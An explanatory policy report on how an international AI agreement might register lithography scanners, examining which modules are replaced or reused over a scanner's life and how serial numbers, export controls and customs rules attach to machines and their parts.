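# What a serial number should identify on a lithography scanner with replaceable modules

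## What would a registry of lithography scanners count?

A lithography scanner is a machine that uses light to print the pattern of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer. A modern processor has dozens of patterned layers, and each one needs at least one pass through a scanner, so a chip factory (a "fab") cannot work without scanners. Only a handful of companies can build the advanced models, so several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict, track or count the machines as well as the chips. A registry would have one entry per scanner, with a number that ties the entry to the machine.

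A scanner is an assembly of large modules that service engineers remove, repair, upgrade and sometimes move to a different machine. After enough of these changes, it is no longer obvious what the serial number identifies.

### How a scanner works

Before exposure, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. The scanner illuminates a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. A narrow slit of light sweeps over the pattern while the mask and wafer both move. This exposes one field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and the wafer then shifts to the next. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds around a hundred fields. The fab then develops the resist, etches the pattern into the material below, and later sends the wafer back for another layer.

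How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor that reflects the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 or 248 nanometres. An immersion scanner is a 193-nanometre machine with water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard model. If k is 0.3, the immersion scanner reaches a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres and the standard EUV scanner about 12.

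EUV machines are built differently because air and glass absorb their shorter-wavelength light. The beam travels in a vacuum and reflects off mirrors, and the mask is also a mirror. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors printed on them. Tom's Hardware counts three manufacturers capable of making advanced DUV machines, including ASML.

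A registry should count immersion scanners as well as EUV machines, because a fab can also get fine lines from an immersion scanner by exposing the same layer several times. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers have made advanced chips this way, at higher cost and with lower yield, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on the method. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes the continuing purchase of immersion tools as a critical gap in the American export controls of 2022, and an EUV-only registry would have the same gap.

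Both kinds of scanner consist of the same main modules. A module is a large subassembly that engineers can remove and replace as a unit. The modules are easiest to learn in the order that light passes through them.

The light comes from a source, which in a DUV machine is a gas laser in its own cabinet that sends its beam to the scanner through a tube. An EUV source fires laser pulses at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second. Each droplet turns into a plasma that glows at 13.5 nanometres, and a curved mirror collects the glow. The illuminator then shapes the light into an even slit and sets the angles at which it reaches the mask. The mask stage carries the mask through that slit four times as fast as the wafer moves, because the image is four times smaller than the mask pattern. The projection optics form this reduced image, using a tall column of lenses in a DUV scanner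 and six mirrors in a standard EUV scanner.

The wafer stage holds the wafer and moves it during measurement and exposure. Many current scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. The metrology frame, a rigid structure isolated from vibration, carries the projection optics and position sensors and provides a fixed reference for all of these movements. Control electronics and software keep the reticle stage and wafer stage in step to within nanometres, and correct for heat and for small errors specific to the installed parts.

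None of these modules prints anything alone, and they do not all sit inside one housing. The laser may be on the floor below, and whether it counts as part of "the scanner" depends on how the term is defined.

### Why a treaty might register scanners

Agreements to limit AI usually target AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. These chips are hard to police. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that manufacturers produce millions a year and that the chips are easy to carry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because that chain is narrow. Scanners are near its narrow end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls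 control of chipmaking equipment and monitoring of fabs the most upstream enforcement point.

A count of scanners also has a use of its own. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab to put an upper bound on the chips it can make. They do not work the bound out, but it is simple arithmetic:

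chips per year ≤ scanners × exposures per scanner per year × chips per wafer ÷ exposures per wafer

Take invented but plausible figures. An EUV scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, which makes 1.05 million exposures. If the chip design needs 20 EUV exposures, that is enough for 52,500 finished wafers, and at 60 large chips per wafer for 3.15 million chips. Real output would be lower, since some chips are defective and other equipment may be the bottleneck. Still, a fab with ten such scanners has a ceiling of 31.5 million, and an eleventh that nobody declared would lift it by a tenth. (So would an upgrade that made all ten machines a tenth faster, which means that a registry needs to know the model as well as the number.)

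Most proposals only restrict who gets the equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on access to EUV machines alongside inspections and verified shutdowns of fabs. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into jurisdictions that would probably comply with a later verification regime. A supplier could follow access rules like these by checking each sale, without anyone keeping a running list of machines.

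The clearest statement of a registry is an older one, in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which sketches a hypothetical agreement. States would tell an international organisation what advanced chips and chipmaking equipment they have, where these are and how they perform, and would provide the "unique identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them". Baker presents this as an illustration, not a policy suggestion, and leaves open which types of equipment a treaty would need to monitor. A state might run undeclared chipmaking machines inside a declared fab, so he proposes inspections, checks for secret rooms, monitoring of purchases, and monitoring of the perimeter for machines "or machine components" going in. The declaration therefore covers whole machines, while the perimeter monitoring also covers parts,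 but Baker does not say how many parts would amount to an undeclared machine.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that requires a register for chips but controls transfers of chipmaking equipment, which it defines to include lithography. Each country files a register of the chips in clusters above a set size, with quantities, locations and serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. Under the article on production, nobody may sell or move chipmaking equipment unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer, and even transfers between member countries need the consensus of an executive council. The commentary names EUV machines as an input worth monitoring from the start.

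That draft counts broken and surplus AI chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and it requires permission to salvage components from them. Its article on production has no such rule for equipment. It is unclear whether a replacement wafer stage counts as "equipment" or only as part of it, because Scher and colleagues leave the full list of equipment to an annex that does not yet exist.

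Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to naming modules. They propose a register of regulated components whose top tier lists EUV systems and, as a separate entry, key optics and lasers, such as Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers. Barcodes or radio tags would identify physical parts, and mismatched inventories could lead to penalties. This is a step towards covering the parts, but it creates a counting problem that they do not discuss. A set of Zeiss mirrors inside an EUV scanner would fall under both entries. If the two entries are added together, whether fitting a spare changes the total depends on whether installed parts are counted. The list, which they present as open-ended, is also uneven. Zeiss and Cymer supply DUV machines too, so it covers parts of immersion scanners without naming the scanners.

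Registering machines gets little attention in the wider literature. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations and two included export controls on fab equipment, but the comparison has no category for a registry of machines. Such a registry has not seemed urgent, they explain, because a secret fab that could make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to be feasible today. That protection weakens if dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, and they conclude that tracking chipmaking equipment would then strengthen the controls.

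### The unit of account

A complete registry of whole scanners could show that none was in a given country, but not whether components had reached it. This distinction mattered in a dispute in the summer of 2026, after the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might be in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported ASML's reply that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had ever made, including 26 decommissioned ones, and that none was in China. ASML also denied having shipped to China any module or component specially designed for such a machine. It needed the second denial because, although many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, some believed that related components could have, through suppliers or other third parties.

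A registry's unit of account is what it counts as one item. This determines which object carries a unique identifier, a number or mark that belongs to one physical object and is never reused. The unit of account serves three purposes.

One purpose of a registry is to give a stable count of scanners. If a fab has ten scanners, the count should stay at ten when an engineer replaces a laser, and rise to eleven only when an eleventh machine can work. If the registry counted light sources, a fab with ten scanners and two spare lasers would appear to have twelve scanners.

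Another purpose of a registry is to let inspectors trace an object over time. An inspector who returns to a fab after three years must be able to confirm that the machine in front of her is the one she saw before and, if it has moved, find out where it has been. Baker describes a check of this kind for chips, in which inspectors choose a random sample of identifiers from the declared list and the operator has to produce the matching chips.

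The unit should also make additions and removals visible. If a wafer stage leaves the building or an extra set of projection optics arrives, at least one entry should no longer match the equipment on the floor. Al Ramiah and colleagues attach penalties to mismatched inventories, which assumes that a mismatch would be detectable.

A single number can do all of this for an AI chip, because the chip leaves the factory as one sealed package and its parts aren't replaced. On a scanner, these purposes conflict because modules can be exchanged. If the number belongs to a heavy part that engineers never exchange, the count stays steady through any repair, but they could replace everything around that part without changing the registry entry. If the machine instead gets a new number whenever a module changes, every exchange is noticed, but the machine's history is split into short records that an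 inspector has to join together.

### Hobbes's ship

Philosophers have an old version of this problem. Plutarch writes that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that people disputed whether it was still the same ship. In *De Corpore* (1655), Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone had kept the old planks as they were removed and then reassembled them in the same order. One could argue that the repaired ship is the original, because there was never a day on which it stopped being the ship of Theseus, or that the reassembled ship is, because it is made of the original planks. They cannot both be the original, because one ship would then be two.

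Hobbes argued that identity depends on the name under which we ask about a thing. A river is the same river as long as it flows from the same source, even if its water changes, whereas a body of water is the same only as long as it consists of the same water. A registry can apply this idea by defining what "the same scanner" means.

The same problem can arise with a scanner. Suppose a fab has ten scanners, the number the treaty allows. Over the years, the modules of scanner number 7 wear out or become outdated, and each is replaced and sent to a workshop. Such wear would be expected, since an expert in a commentary from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimates that these machines need the manufacturer's maintenance about every six months. Hobbes's collector had only old planks, but a workshop can repair a module until it is as good as before. Eventually the workshop has all the original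 modules, and somebody assembles them into a second working scanner.

The registry may assign number 7 to the machine that never left the fab floor, which leaves the rebuilt scanner undeclared. Or it may assign the number to the rebuilt scanner because it contains the original parts, which leaves the machine on the fab floor without an entry. Either way, the registry has ten entries while eleven scanners print chips, so the fab is one over its limit.

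The number of scanners is therefore a separate question from which one is the original, and either can be in doubt when the other is not. If the fab scraps every old module, people could still dispute whether number 7 survived its repairs, but there is plainly one machine and the limit holds. The opposite case is worse for a treaty. A workshop could build the extra scanner from a light source that once served number 2, a wafer stage from number 5 and projection optics that never belonged to any machine. That would add an eleventh scanner without raising Hobbes's puzzle, since nobody would mistake it for the original of anything.

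Which machine is the original still matters in practice, because export licences, service contracts and inspectors' notes all refer to a particular scanner. A limit on chipmaking capacity applies to the number of scanners that can work, so a registry used to enforce it must also keep some record of modules that are not currently in any scanner.

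## Which parts of a scanner are replaced during its life?

In the story of scanner number 7, every module is eventually replaced. This is clearly true of parts of the light source, whose makers publish service intervals. There is less evidence for the projection optics and the metrology frame, and most of it comes from ASML and its suppliers, who tend to write about replacement when they are advertising a faster repair or less waste.

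Engineers remove modules for four main reasons. Some parts are consumables, which wear out at a predictable rate. Others fail, and a workshop repairs them for reuse. Upgrades replace working modules with faster or more accurate ones. When a scanner is taken out of service, its owner or manufacturer may harvest the good modules for use elsewhere. Consumables should worry registry operators less than repairs, upgrades and harvesting, any of which can leave a working module in a warehouse.

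### Light sources

The tin droplet generator, which feeds an EUV source, has one of the shortest lives of any module. ASML raised its life from about 100 hours in 2014 to more than 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous running) in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). After visiting ASML's factory that autumn, the industry site EUV Litho reported that the generator had been a major source of downtime. But the NXE:3400C, the model then in production, let engineers add tin as solid bars without depressurising the chamber.

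The collector, the curved mirror that gathers the light, is next to the exploding tin. A stream of gas carries off stray fragments, but the mirror still gets dirty. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that today's ASML sources typically run well over a year before engineers need to swap the collector for a clean one. Older figures are much worse. Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, summarised a talk in which ASML reported a 10% loss of reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous operation. (A fab may keep using a collector that has lost a tenth of its reflectivity, so this was not necessarily the interval between swaps.)

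The swap has also become quicker. Engineers once had to take apart much of the scanner to reach the collector, but EUV Litho saw new doors on the NXE:3400C that made access easier. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported that replacing a defective mirror on that model should take eight to ten hours instead of 48. It did not specify which mirror, but it was probably the collector. If the collector is replaced every year and a half, a ten-year-old scanner would be on its seventh.

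The carbon dioxide laser that fires at the droplets, known as the drive laser, is bigger than the scanner. Its German manufacturer, TRUMPF, has more than 500 service employees and spare parts centres in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML does most of the repairs, and TRUMPF's specialists do the 5% that ASML cannot. There is no public interval for replacing a whole drive laser, and given its size, engineers seem more likely to replace parts of it. A registry would need records from both companies to track those parts.

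In a DUV laser, the service schedule depends largely on the chamber, where an electrical discharge makes a gas emit light. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, used to service its immersion models every 30 billion pulses, which a busy fab reached in seven to eight months. In 2017 it introduced a chamber that extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, or nine to eleven months at the same pace. Its 2020 model has a newer chamber that allows a year between scheduled services, according to *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

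Cymer also offered longer-lived chambers and optics as an upgrade for lasers already in fabs. An old laser can therefore be given the main parts of a newer model without leaving the fab.

### Illuminator mirrors

Contamination is the main threat to an EUV scanner's mirrors beyond the light source. The machine has about ten mirrors, so small losses multiply. If each mirror reflects 1% less light, the scanner loses about a tenth of its output (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Van Kampen (2016) estimates that five atomic layers of carbon on each mirror, or a fifth of a single layer of tin, are enough to cause this loss.

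Engineers can replace the illuminator's mirrors. In *Method for Replacing a Mirror in a Projection Exposure Apparatus*, a patent held by the German optics company Zeiss, Petri, Runde and colleagues (2022) say that a swap has so far required a lot of adjustment inside the machine, and they propose doing most of it outside. In their method, engineers measure the position and angle of the old mirror's surface relative to its mounting points, then measure the new mirror on the same instrument, preferably within hours so that the instrument does not drift. They add spacers to the new mirror's mounting points or remove material from them until its surface will sit where the old one did.

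This leaves the new mirror fitted to one particular scanner. Moving it to another would presumably require repeating the procedure. Petri and colleagues say the method would also suit a collector or a projection mirror.

### Are projection optics replaced routinely?

Zeiss also makes ASML's projection optics. Public evidence shows that engineers can replace single lenses and mirrors in these optics, but not that they do so often, so we can't assume that they replace them in the same way as a collector.

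The most detailed account for DUV scanners is another Zeiss patent, *Lithographic Projection Objective* (Rogalsky, Bittner and colleagues, 2013). It mainly concerns the last lens of an immersion scanner, which touches the water. The water can attack the lens's coating and glass, and the light is highly concentrated there. The patent describes how to replace one or two elements at the customer's site, so that the whole column of lenses doesn't have to be shipped back to the manufacturer.

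A replacement lens can be new or come from a pool of lenses removed from other scanners and repolished. Repolishing thins a lens by anything from a few micrometres to more than 100. In one worked example, a lens that had lost 30 micrometres gave an image error of over 110 nanometres. Repositioning the other elements cut this error by about a factor of ten. Further corrections, including reshaping a second element, brought it below the acceptable limit of 0.3 nanometres.

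The pool keeps scanners from standing idle while their lenses are repolished. The fab takes a lens that is ready, and its own lens later goes to another fab. After a few such repairs, a lens column may contain glass from several other machines but still have its original serial number. The ship of Theseus problem therefore applies to modules as well as to whole scanners.

In EUV scanners, each projection mirror can be a separate module. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) presents the design of ASML's newest EUV line, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. The slides list individually swappable mirrors, in both the illuminator and the projection optics, among the features that make the machine easier to service.

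The patent application *Method for Maintaining a Projection Exposure Apparatus* (2023) describes a design in which six mirror modules surround a central frame of sensors. Each module is positioned relative to that frame, so an engineer can remove one and put it back, or fit an identical spare, without recalibrating the other five. Much of the application, however, is about avoiding replacement. Once a module is out, a robot arm can reach into the gap to inspect the remaining mirrors, clean them with plasma, or change a faulty sensor or actuator.

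An identical spare is sometimes not good enough, because each set of optics has its own small errors. *Method for Producing an Optical Imaging System for a Microlithography Apparatus* (2026), also a patent application, describes a way to correct these errors using a temporary mirror. The manufacturer makes two nearly identical mirrors and measures both on the same instrument. One goes into the scanner at the customer's site, where engineers align the optics and measure the remaining errors. The manufacturer then machines the other mirror so that its shape cancels those errors, and engineers replace the temporary mirror with it. The method can restore existing optics as well as build new ones.

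A mirror made in this way corrects the errors of one set of optics, so it would probably be a poor spare for any other. The same stand-in can be used in several sets of optics in turn, and in some cases it may perform well enough to stay in the machine.

Patents and design slides show what engineers have prepared for. None of these sources gives a replacement interval for projection optics or says how many lenses or mirrors engineers have replaced in the field. Most plausibly, projection optics normally stay with their scanner for years, engineers sometimes clean or replace a degraded element, and they rarely replace or return the whole assembly. A registry should not treat projection optics as permanent, but it should not expect a steady flow of used ones through repair shops either.

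### Stages, electronics and upgrades

Wafer stages are removed from scanners. *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023) includes a photograph of a technician dismantling one for reuse. On the 0.55 machine, ASML redesigned the connections to the wafer stage and to the clamp that holds the wafer, so that the scanner recovers faster after a swap. Engineers can also remove the mask stage without disturbing other parts. These design choices suggest that stages don't last as long as the machine, but ASML has not published a replacement interval for them.

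Some parts are replaced to improve a scanner's performance, not because they have worn out. ASML's NXE:3800E has faster wafer stages, a new wafer handler and a more powerful light source than the model before it, and exposes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, in 2025 the company upgraded machines of this type already in fabs to the full specification. It also sells packages that turn older systems into improved models. Brunton (2022) notes in *Designing for circularity* that the modular design allows such work at the customer's site. The model name in a scanner's registry entry can therefore become out of date even if the scanner has not moved.

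The only public estimate of how much of a scanner changes in an upgrade is second-hand. Circle Economy's *Extending the Lifespan of Semiconductor Equipment Through Module Upgrades and Remanufacturing* (2024) reports that 40% of the original components stay, 30% are replaced with new modules, and 30% are replaced with remanufactured ones. Many of the remanufactured modules presumably worked in another machine first. The figures are suspiciously round, and Circle Economy does not explain how it counts components.

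Electronic parts also need replacing because suppliers stop making them. The PAS 5500, a family of DUV machines that ASML introduced in the early 1990s, is still in wide use, and ASML intends to support it until at least 2035. Some of the original electronic components are obsolete, and the engineers who understood them are retiring. ASML therefore redesigns critical components with modern technology, in some cases after reverse engineering its own old ones. It does not redesign the mechanical and optical parts in this way, and relies on its existing suppliers to keep them available. A 30-year-old scanner may thus have its original lens and a control board designed after the machine was built.

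### The metrology frame

The metrology frame seems the module least likely to be replaced during a scanner's life. It carries the projection lens, the position sensors, and parts of the immersion system and the temperature controls, all of which engineers have to detach before they can exchange the frame.

ASML nevertheless gets frames back. *The House of Re-use*, a 2023 article by Calon, Platz and Quesada Ortega of the company's re-use team, describes a type of DUV metrology frame that came back when customers upgraded. These frames fitted neither earlier nor later systems, so without a way to convert them, ASML would have had to scrap them all, a total of 13 tons of metal a year.

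The team compared the returned frame with the one in the successor system and worked out which holes, surfaces and other features were missing. It turned out that machining could add them. Corrosion had also built up in the channels that carry cooling water through the frame, so the team specified that each round of rework should polish away 0.1 millimetres of metal with sandpaper. (They then asked for future designs to have channels that are easier to reach.)

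The more important change was that the workshop began machining all the interfaces on a reused frame at once. Previously, it had machined only the features needed for the system the frame was going to, which tied the frame to that system. The team found that machining all the interfaces together was cheaper and more useful. The resulting frame fits both the earlier and the later system, so ASML can wait to see which is in demand before deciding where to use it.

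Because these frames are reused, the registry cannot simply put the number on the heaviest part and assume that it never moves. A number attached to one of these frames could have left a fab and reappeared years later in another customer's scanner, of a different model. Calon and colleagues do not say how many frames come back, or whether the customers' machines kept running with different frames. If a frame weighs about a ton, which is a guess, 13 tons would be 13 frames a year, a small number for a company that sells hundreds of scanners annually. An upgrade that sends the frame back suggests that the machines did keep running. The case covers only DUV frames.

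### Where the replacements come from

Frames are one example of a general policy. Calon and colleagues list ASML's design rules, one of which requires all spare parts to be repairable. Another requires a way to convert or harvest older hardware for a configuration that is still in demand. ASML reused 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factories in 2025, up from 88% in 2024, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation*. In 2023 its target for 2025 was 95%, but it eventually reported against a target of 90%.

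The 90% covers everything that comes back, from small parts to whole modules, and ASML does not break it down, so the rate for wafer stages or lenses may be different. Overall, though, removed parts are usually reused. Middleton reports that reusing service parts saved ASML €781 million in 2022, and that parts from repair and harvesting had allowed it to start building extra modules.

A repaired part is also hard to recognise as used. ASML holds it to the same standard as a new one, and Brunton describes how the company had to relax its cosmetic rules, which had allowed hardly any scratches. Much of the repair work happens close to customers. In 2023 ASML had local repair centres in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, and planned to have at least one in every region where it has customers. An inspector tracing a module would have to look at these centres as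 well as the fabs.

Whole machines are also resold, though in smaller numbers. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many with a second or third owner. ASML (2026) reported selling 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025, compared with 300 new ones in 2025. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) explains that ASML buys back older scanners, reconditions whole machines or individual parts, and resells them. In a typical year it refurbished around 30 systems, all of them DUV machines, and 20 to 25 belonged to the old PAS family. A treaty on advanced chips might well leave out these PAS scanners, which make up most of the trade, but the rest were from ASML's newer TWINSCAN family, which includes the immersion models.

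Scanners that are no longer in use can also become donors of parts. ASML's *Circular economy* lists harvesting parts from decommissioned systems as part of its refurbishment strategy, and Powers adds that the company buys back outdated models to upgrade their modules and use them in newer models. More than 5,000 ASML machines were running at the end of 2022. If those were 95% of the total, some 260 were not running, and any of them could have supplied parts to several others. The 26 EUV machines that ASML has decommissioned are also potential donors, and more sensitive ones. In a registry of whole scanners, each of these machines would have a closed entry, even if its wafer stage and light source were still in use elsewhere.

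### Which modules fit other scanners

Harvested and spare modules can be used in more scanners if they fit more models, which ASML is trying to achieve. According to van Schoot and colleagues, the 0.55 EUV scanner shares five of its eight main parts with the 0.33 line, including the wafer stage and the wafer handler. The light source is also common, although it sits at a different angle. The projection optics are new. ASML hopes to have a single platform for all its EUV machines early in the next decade.

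This makes sense for a manufacturer, which can stock fewer types of spare and develop new machines faster. For a registry, it means that the model of scanner a module came from will become less and less useful for predicting where the module could go next. Whether anyone other than ASML could install and align such a module is a separate question, as is how many spares exist.

The table lists modules roughly from most to least frequently replaced. Only the droplet generator, the laser chamber and the collector have published replacement intervals, so the order of the others is an estimate.

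| Module | How often engineers replace it | What else it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tin droplet generator (EUV) | After 1,000 hours or more in 2019; probably less often now | Probably both EUV lines, which have a common source |
| Laser chamber (DUV) | At service intervals of seven to eight months on older lasers, a year on a 2020 model | Some newer chambers fit older lasers |
| Collector (EUV) | After well over a year | Probably both EUV lines |
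| Electronics | On failure, or when a component becomes obsolete | Redesigned components can replace the originals in old machines |
| Drive laser (EUV) | Frequent repairs; no public interval for the whole laser | Probably both EUV lines |
| Wafer stage | On failure or in an upgrade; no public interval | Both EUV lines |
| Illuminator mirrors | Occasionally; no public interval | Scanners of the same design, after work on the mounting points |
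| Projection optics | Single elements occasionally, the whole assembly probably rarely | Scanners of the same design; some mirrors suit only one set of optics |
| Metrology frame (DUV) | In some upgrades | Earlier and later models, after machining |

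## What do serial numbers and export rules attach to now?

A reused metrology frame can move from one customer's scanner to another's, so anyone building a registry on existing serial numbers would need to know which part of the scanner each number belongs to. ASML does not publish how it assigns serial numbers, which part carries the plate, or whether a machine keeps its number after a rebuild.

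ASML's *Refurbished systems* describes factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands that take old PAS machines apart into individual modules, repair the modules, and reassemble them into "like-new" machines with a new warranty. It does not specify whether each module returns to its original machine. If modules from different machines are mixed, the serial number on a finished machine may identify little more than the part that holds the serial plate.

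### Plates and part numbers

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to mark each machine with their name and address, the type, the year of construction and the serial number, "if any". The marking must be visible, legible and permanent, but the manufacturer chooses where to put it. If it is on a cover panel, a workshop could replace everything behind the panel without changing the marking.

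The directive also treats several units as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A laser on the floor below could therefore be part of the scanner, even if it has its own nameplate.

A regulation that replaces the directive in January 2027 counts an altered machine as new if someone has made a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer did not plan for and that makes the machine dangerous enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. ASML plans its own upgrades, so they would not normally count, however many modules they replace. The test makes sense for safety law, but a change that doubled a scanner's output without endangering anyone would matter more for a treaty.

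Modules have numbers too. ASML parts on the second-hand market usually carry a 12-digit code in a format inherited from Philips, one of the company's founders. The code identifies the type of part, so two wafer stages of the same design have the same code, and an inspector would need a serial number to tell them apart. Large modules very probably have serial numbers, since a manufacturer needs them for repairs and warranties, but no public list shows which modules do.

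### What the machine reports

A fab's central computer exchanges messages with each machine on the floor. In the long-established protocol for these messages, the standard reply to the computer's "are you there?" query contains the machine's model and software revision but not its serial number.

A newer standard from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, does give modules their own identity fields. SEMI E120, the Common Equipment Model, describes a machine as a tree, with the whole machine at the top and modules, subsystems and smaller devices below. Each element has fields for its supplier, its model and an "immutable ID", an identifier that never changes, such as a serial number. SEMI uses "module" only for units that handle or process wafers, so a light source might appear as a subsystem, but it would still have the same fields.

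The industry already has a format for listing the parts of a machine, which is encouraging for a registry. The format has fields for identifying numbers, but scanner manufacturers do not publish what they enter there, or how many levels of parts they list. A control board can report a number stored in its own memory, but a mirror has no electronics, so somebody has to enter its number by hand. If the mirror were replaced, the scanner would keep reporting the old one until somebody updated the record.

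### How export rules classify scanners

Export rules make little use of any of these numbers. They mostly classify a machine by what it can do.

On the American list of goods that may need an export licence, the main entry for chipmaking equipment is 3B001. It includes every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and therefore every EUV machine. It includes a 193-nanometre scanner only if its resolution is 45 nanometres or finer and its overlay error, the error in placing one layer on top of another, is no more than 2.4 nanometres. Resolution is calculated with the half-pitch formula, with k fixed at 0.25. An immersion scanner meets the resolution limit (193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36), but a dry scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93 does not (193 × 0.25 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 52). Immersion scanners with larger overlay errors come under a separate entry, 3B993.

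The Netherlands has similar thresholds. EUV machines are on the EU's common list, and in 2023 the Dutch government added controls on immersion scanners with an overlay error of up to 1.5 nanometres. In September 2024 it extended these controls to less accurate immersion scanners. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, notes that licensing of two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, then moved from Washington to The Hague.

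An upgrade can move a scanner across the thresholds because they describe performance. The overlay figure is for layers exposed on the same wafer stage, so a better stage could change a machine's classification while its serial number stayed the same. The American Enterprise Institute describes a related problem with software. In December 2024 the American government restricted programs that could unlock settings useful for multiple exposures, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to write their own.

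### When is a part a controlled item?

The 3B001 entry also covers "specially designed" components and accessories. The American definition of this phrase includes any part for use in a listed machine, along with anything whose development gave it the properties responsible for the listed performance. It then excludes screws, washers, wires and similar items, as well as any part with the same function, performance and fit as one used in a machine that is in production and is either not on the list or listed only under the lightest controls.

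A wafer stage that fits both of ASML's EUV lines remains controlled because both lines are listed. A laser chamber that works equally well in an immersion scanner and an old dry one might be released from the controls, even though the immersion scanner can't print without it. Sharing modules across models, which ASML does to save money, could therefore take some modules out of the controls.

The EU's export control list also covers specially designed components, but it doesn't define "specially designed", so exporters and licensing officials have to judge each case. The list applies to both new and used goods. It also bars exporters from avoiding the controls by shipping a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product, if the component is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed.

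Under American rules, whether a part counts as a separate item depends on whether it is installed. When an exporter ships a complete scanner, the scanner's licence also covers the normal parts inside it, such as the projection lens. An exporter that ships one of those parts as a spare has to classify it separately.

For some goods and destinations, a licence exception lets an exporter send one-for-one replacement parts to repair a machine it exported legally, but not to build up a stock. The old part must be destroyed or returned. This is about as close as export rules come to tracking individual modules. If every swap on scanner number 7 had worked this way, no workshop near the fab could have collected the old modules, although the manufacturer still could have.

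### A scanner in crates

Under rule 2(a) of the Harmonized System, the classification that nearly all customs authorities use, a machine that arrives unassembled or disassembled counts as the complete machine. An incomplete machine also counts if it already has the "essential character" of the finished article. Another provision treats separate units joined by cables or pipes as one machine if they perform a clearly defined function together, which seems to include a scanner and its laser.

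A treaty could borrow this rule, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that "essential character" is a matter of judgement, and no list of modules settles it. A scanner without its mask stage would probably pass, but one without its projection optics is a harder case.

The rule also applies only to goods presented to customs together. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons and travels on several aircraft, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The EU lets an importer ask for split consignments to count as one machine, but a smuggler would send the modules separately, perhaps to different companies over several years, and customs officers would see only parts. The customs code for these parts covers parts of all kinds of chipmaking machines, so trade figures would not distinguish a wafer stage from a bracket.

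The American Enterprise Institute calls smuggling a machine in pieces a real risk and recommends extending export controls to vital components. But it recommends controlling whole machines first, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that would cover both chipmaking machines and their parts. U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and would extend American controls to their exports if they did not. House members introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the Senate version cited here followed on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text later that month. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast,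 said the bill would limit China's access to "the most critical machines and parts".

The bill was not yet law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. Allies would have eight months to comply, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which matches the 240 days in the House committee's text.

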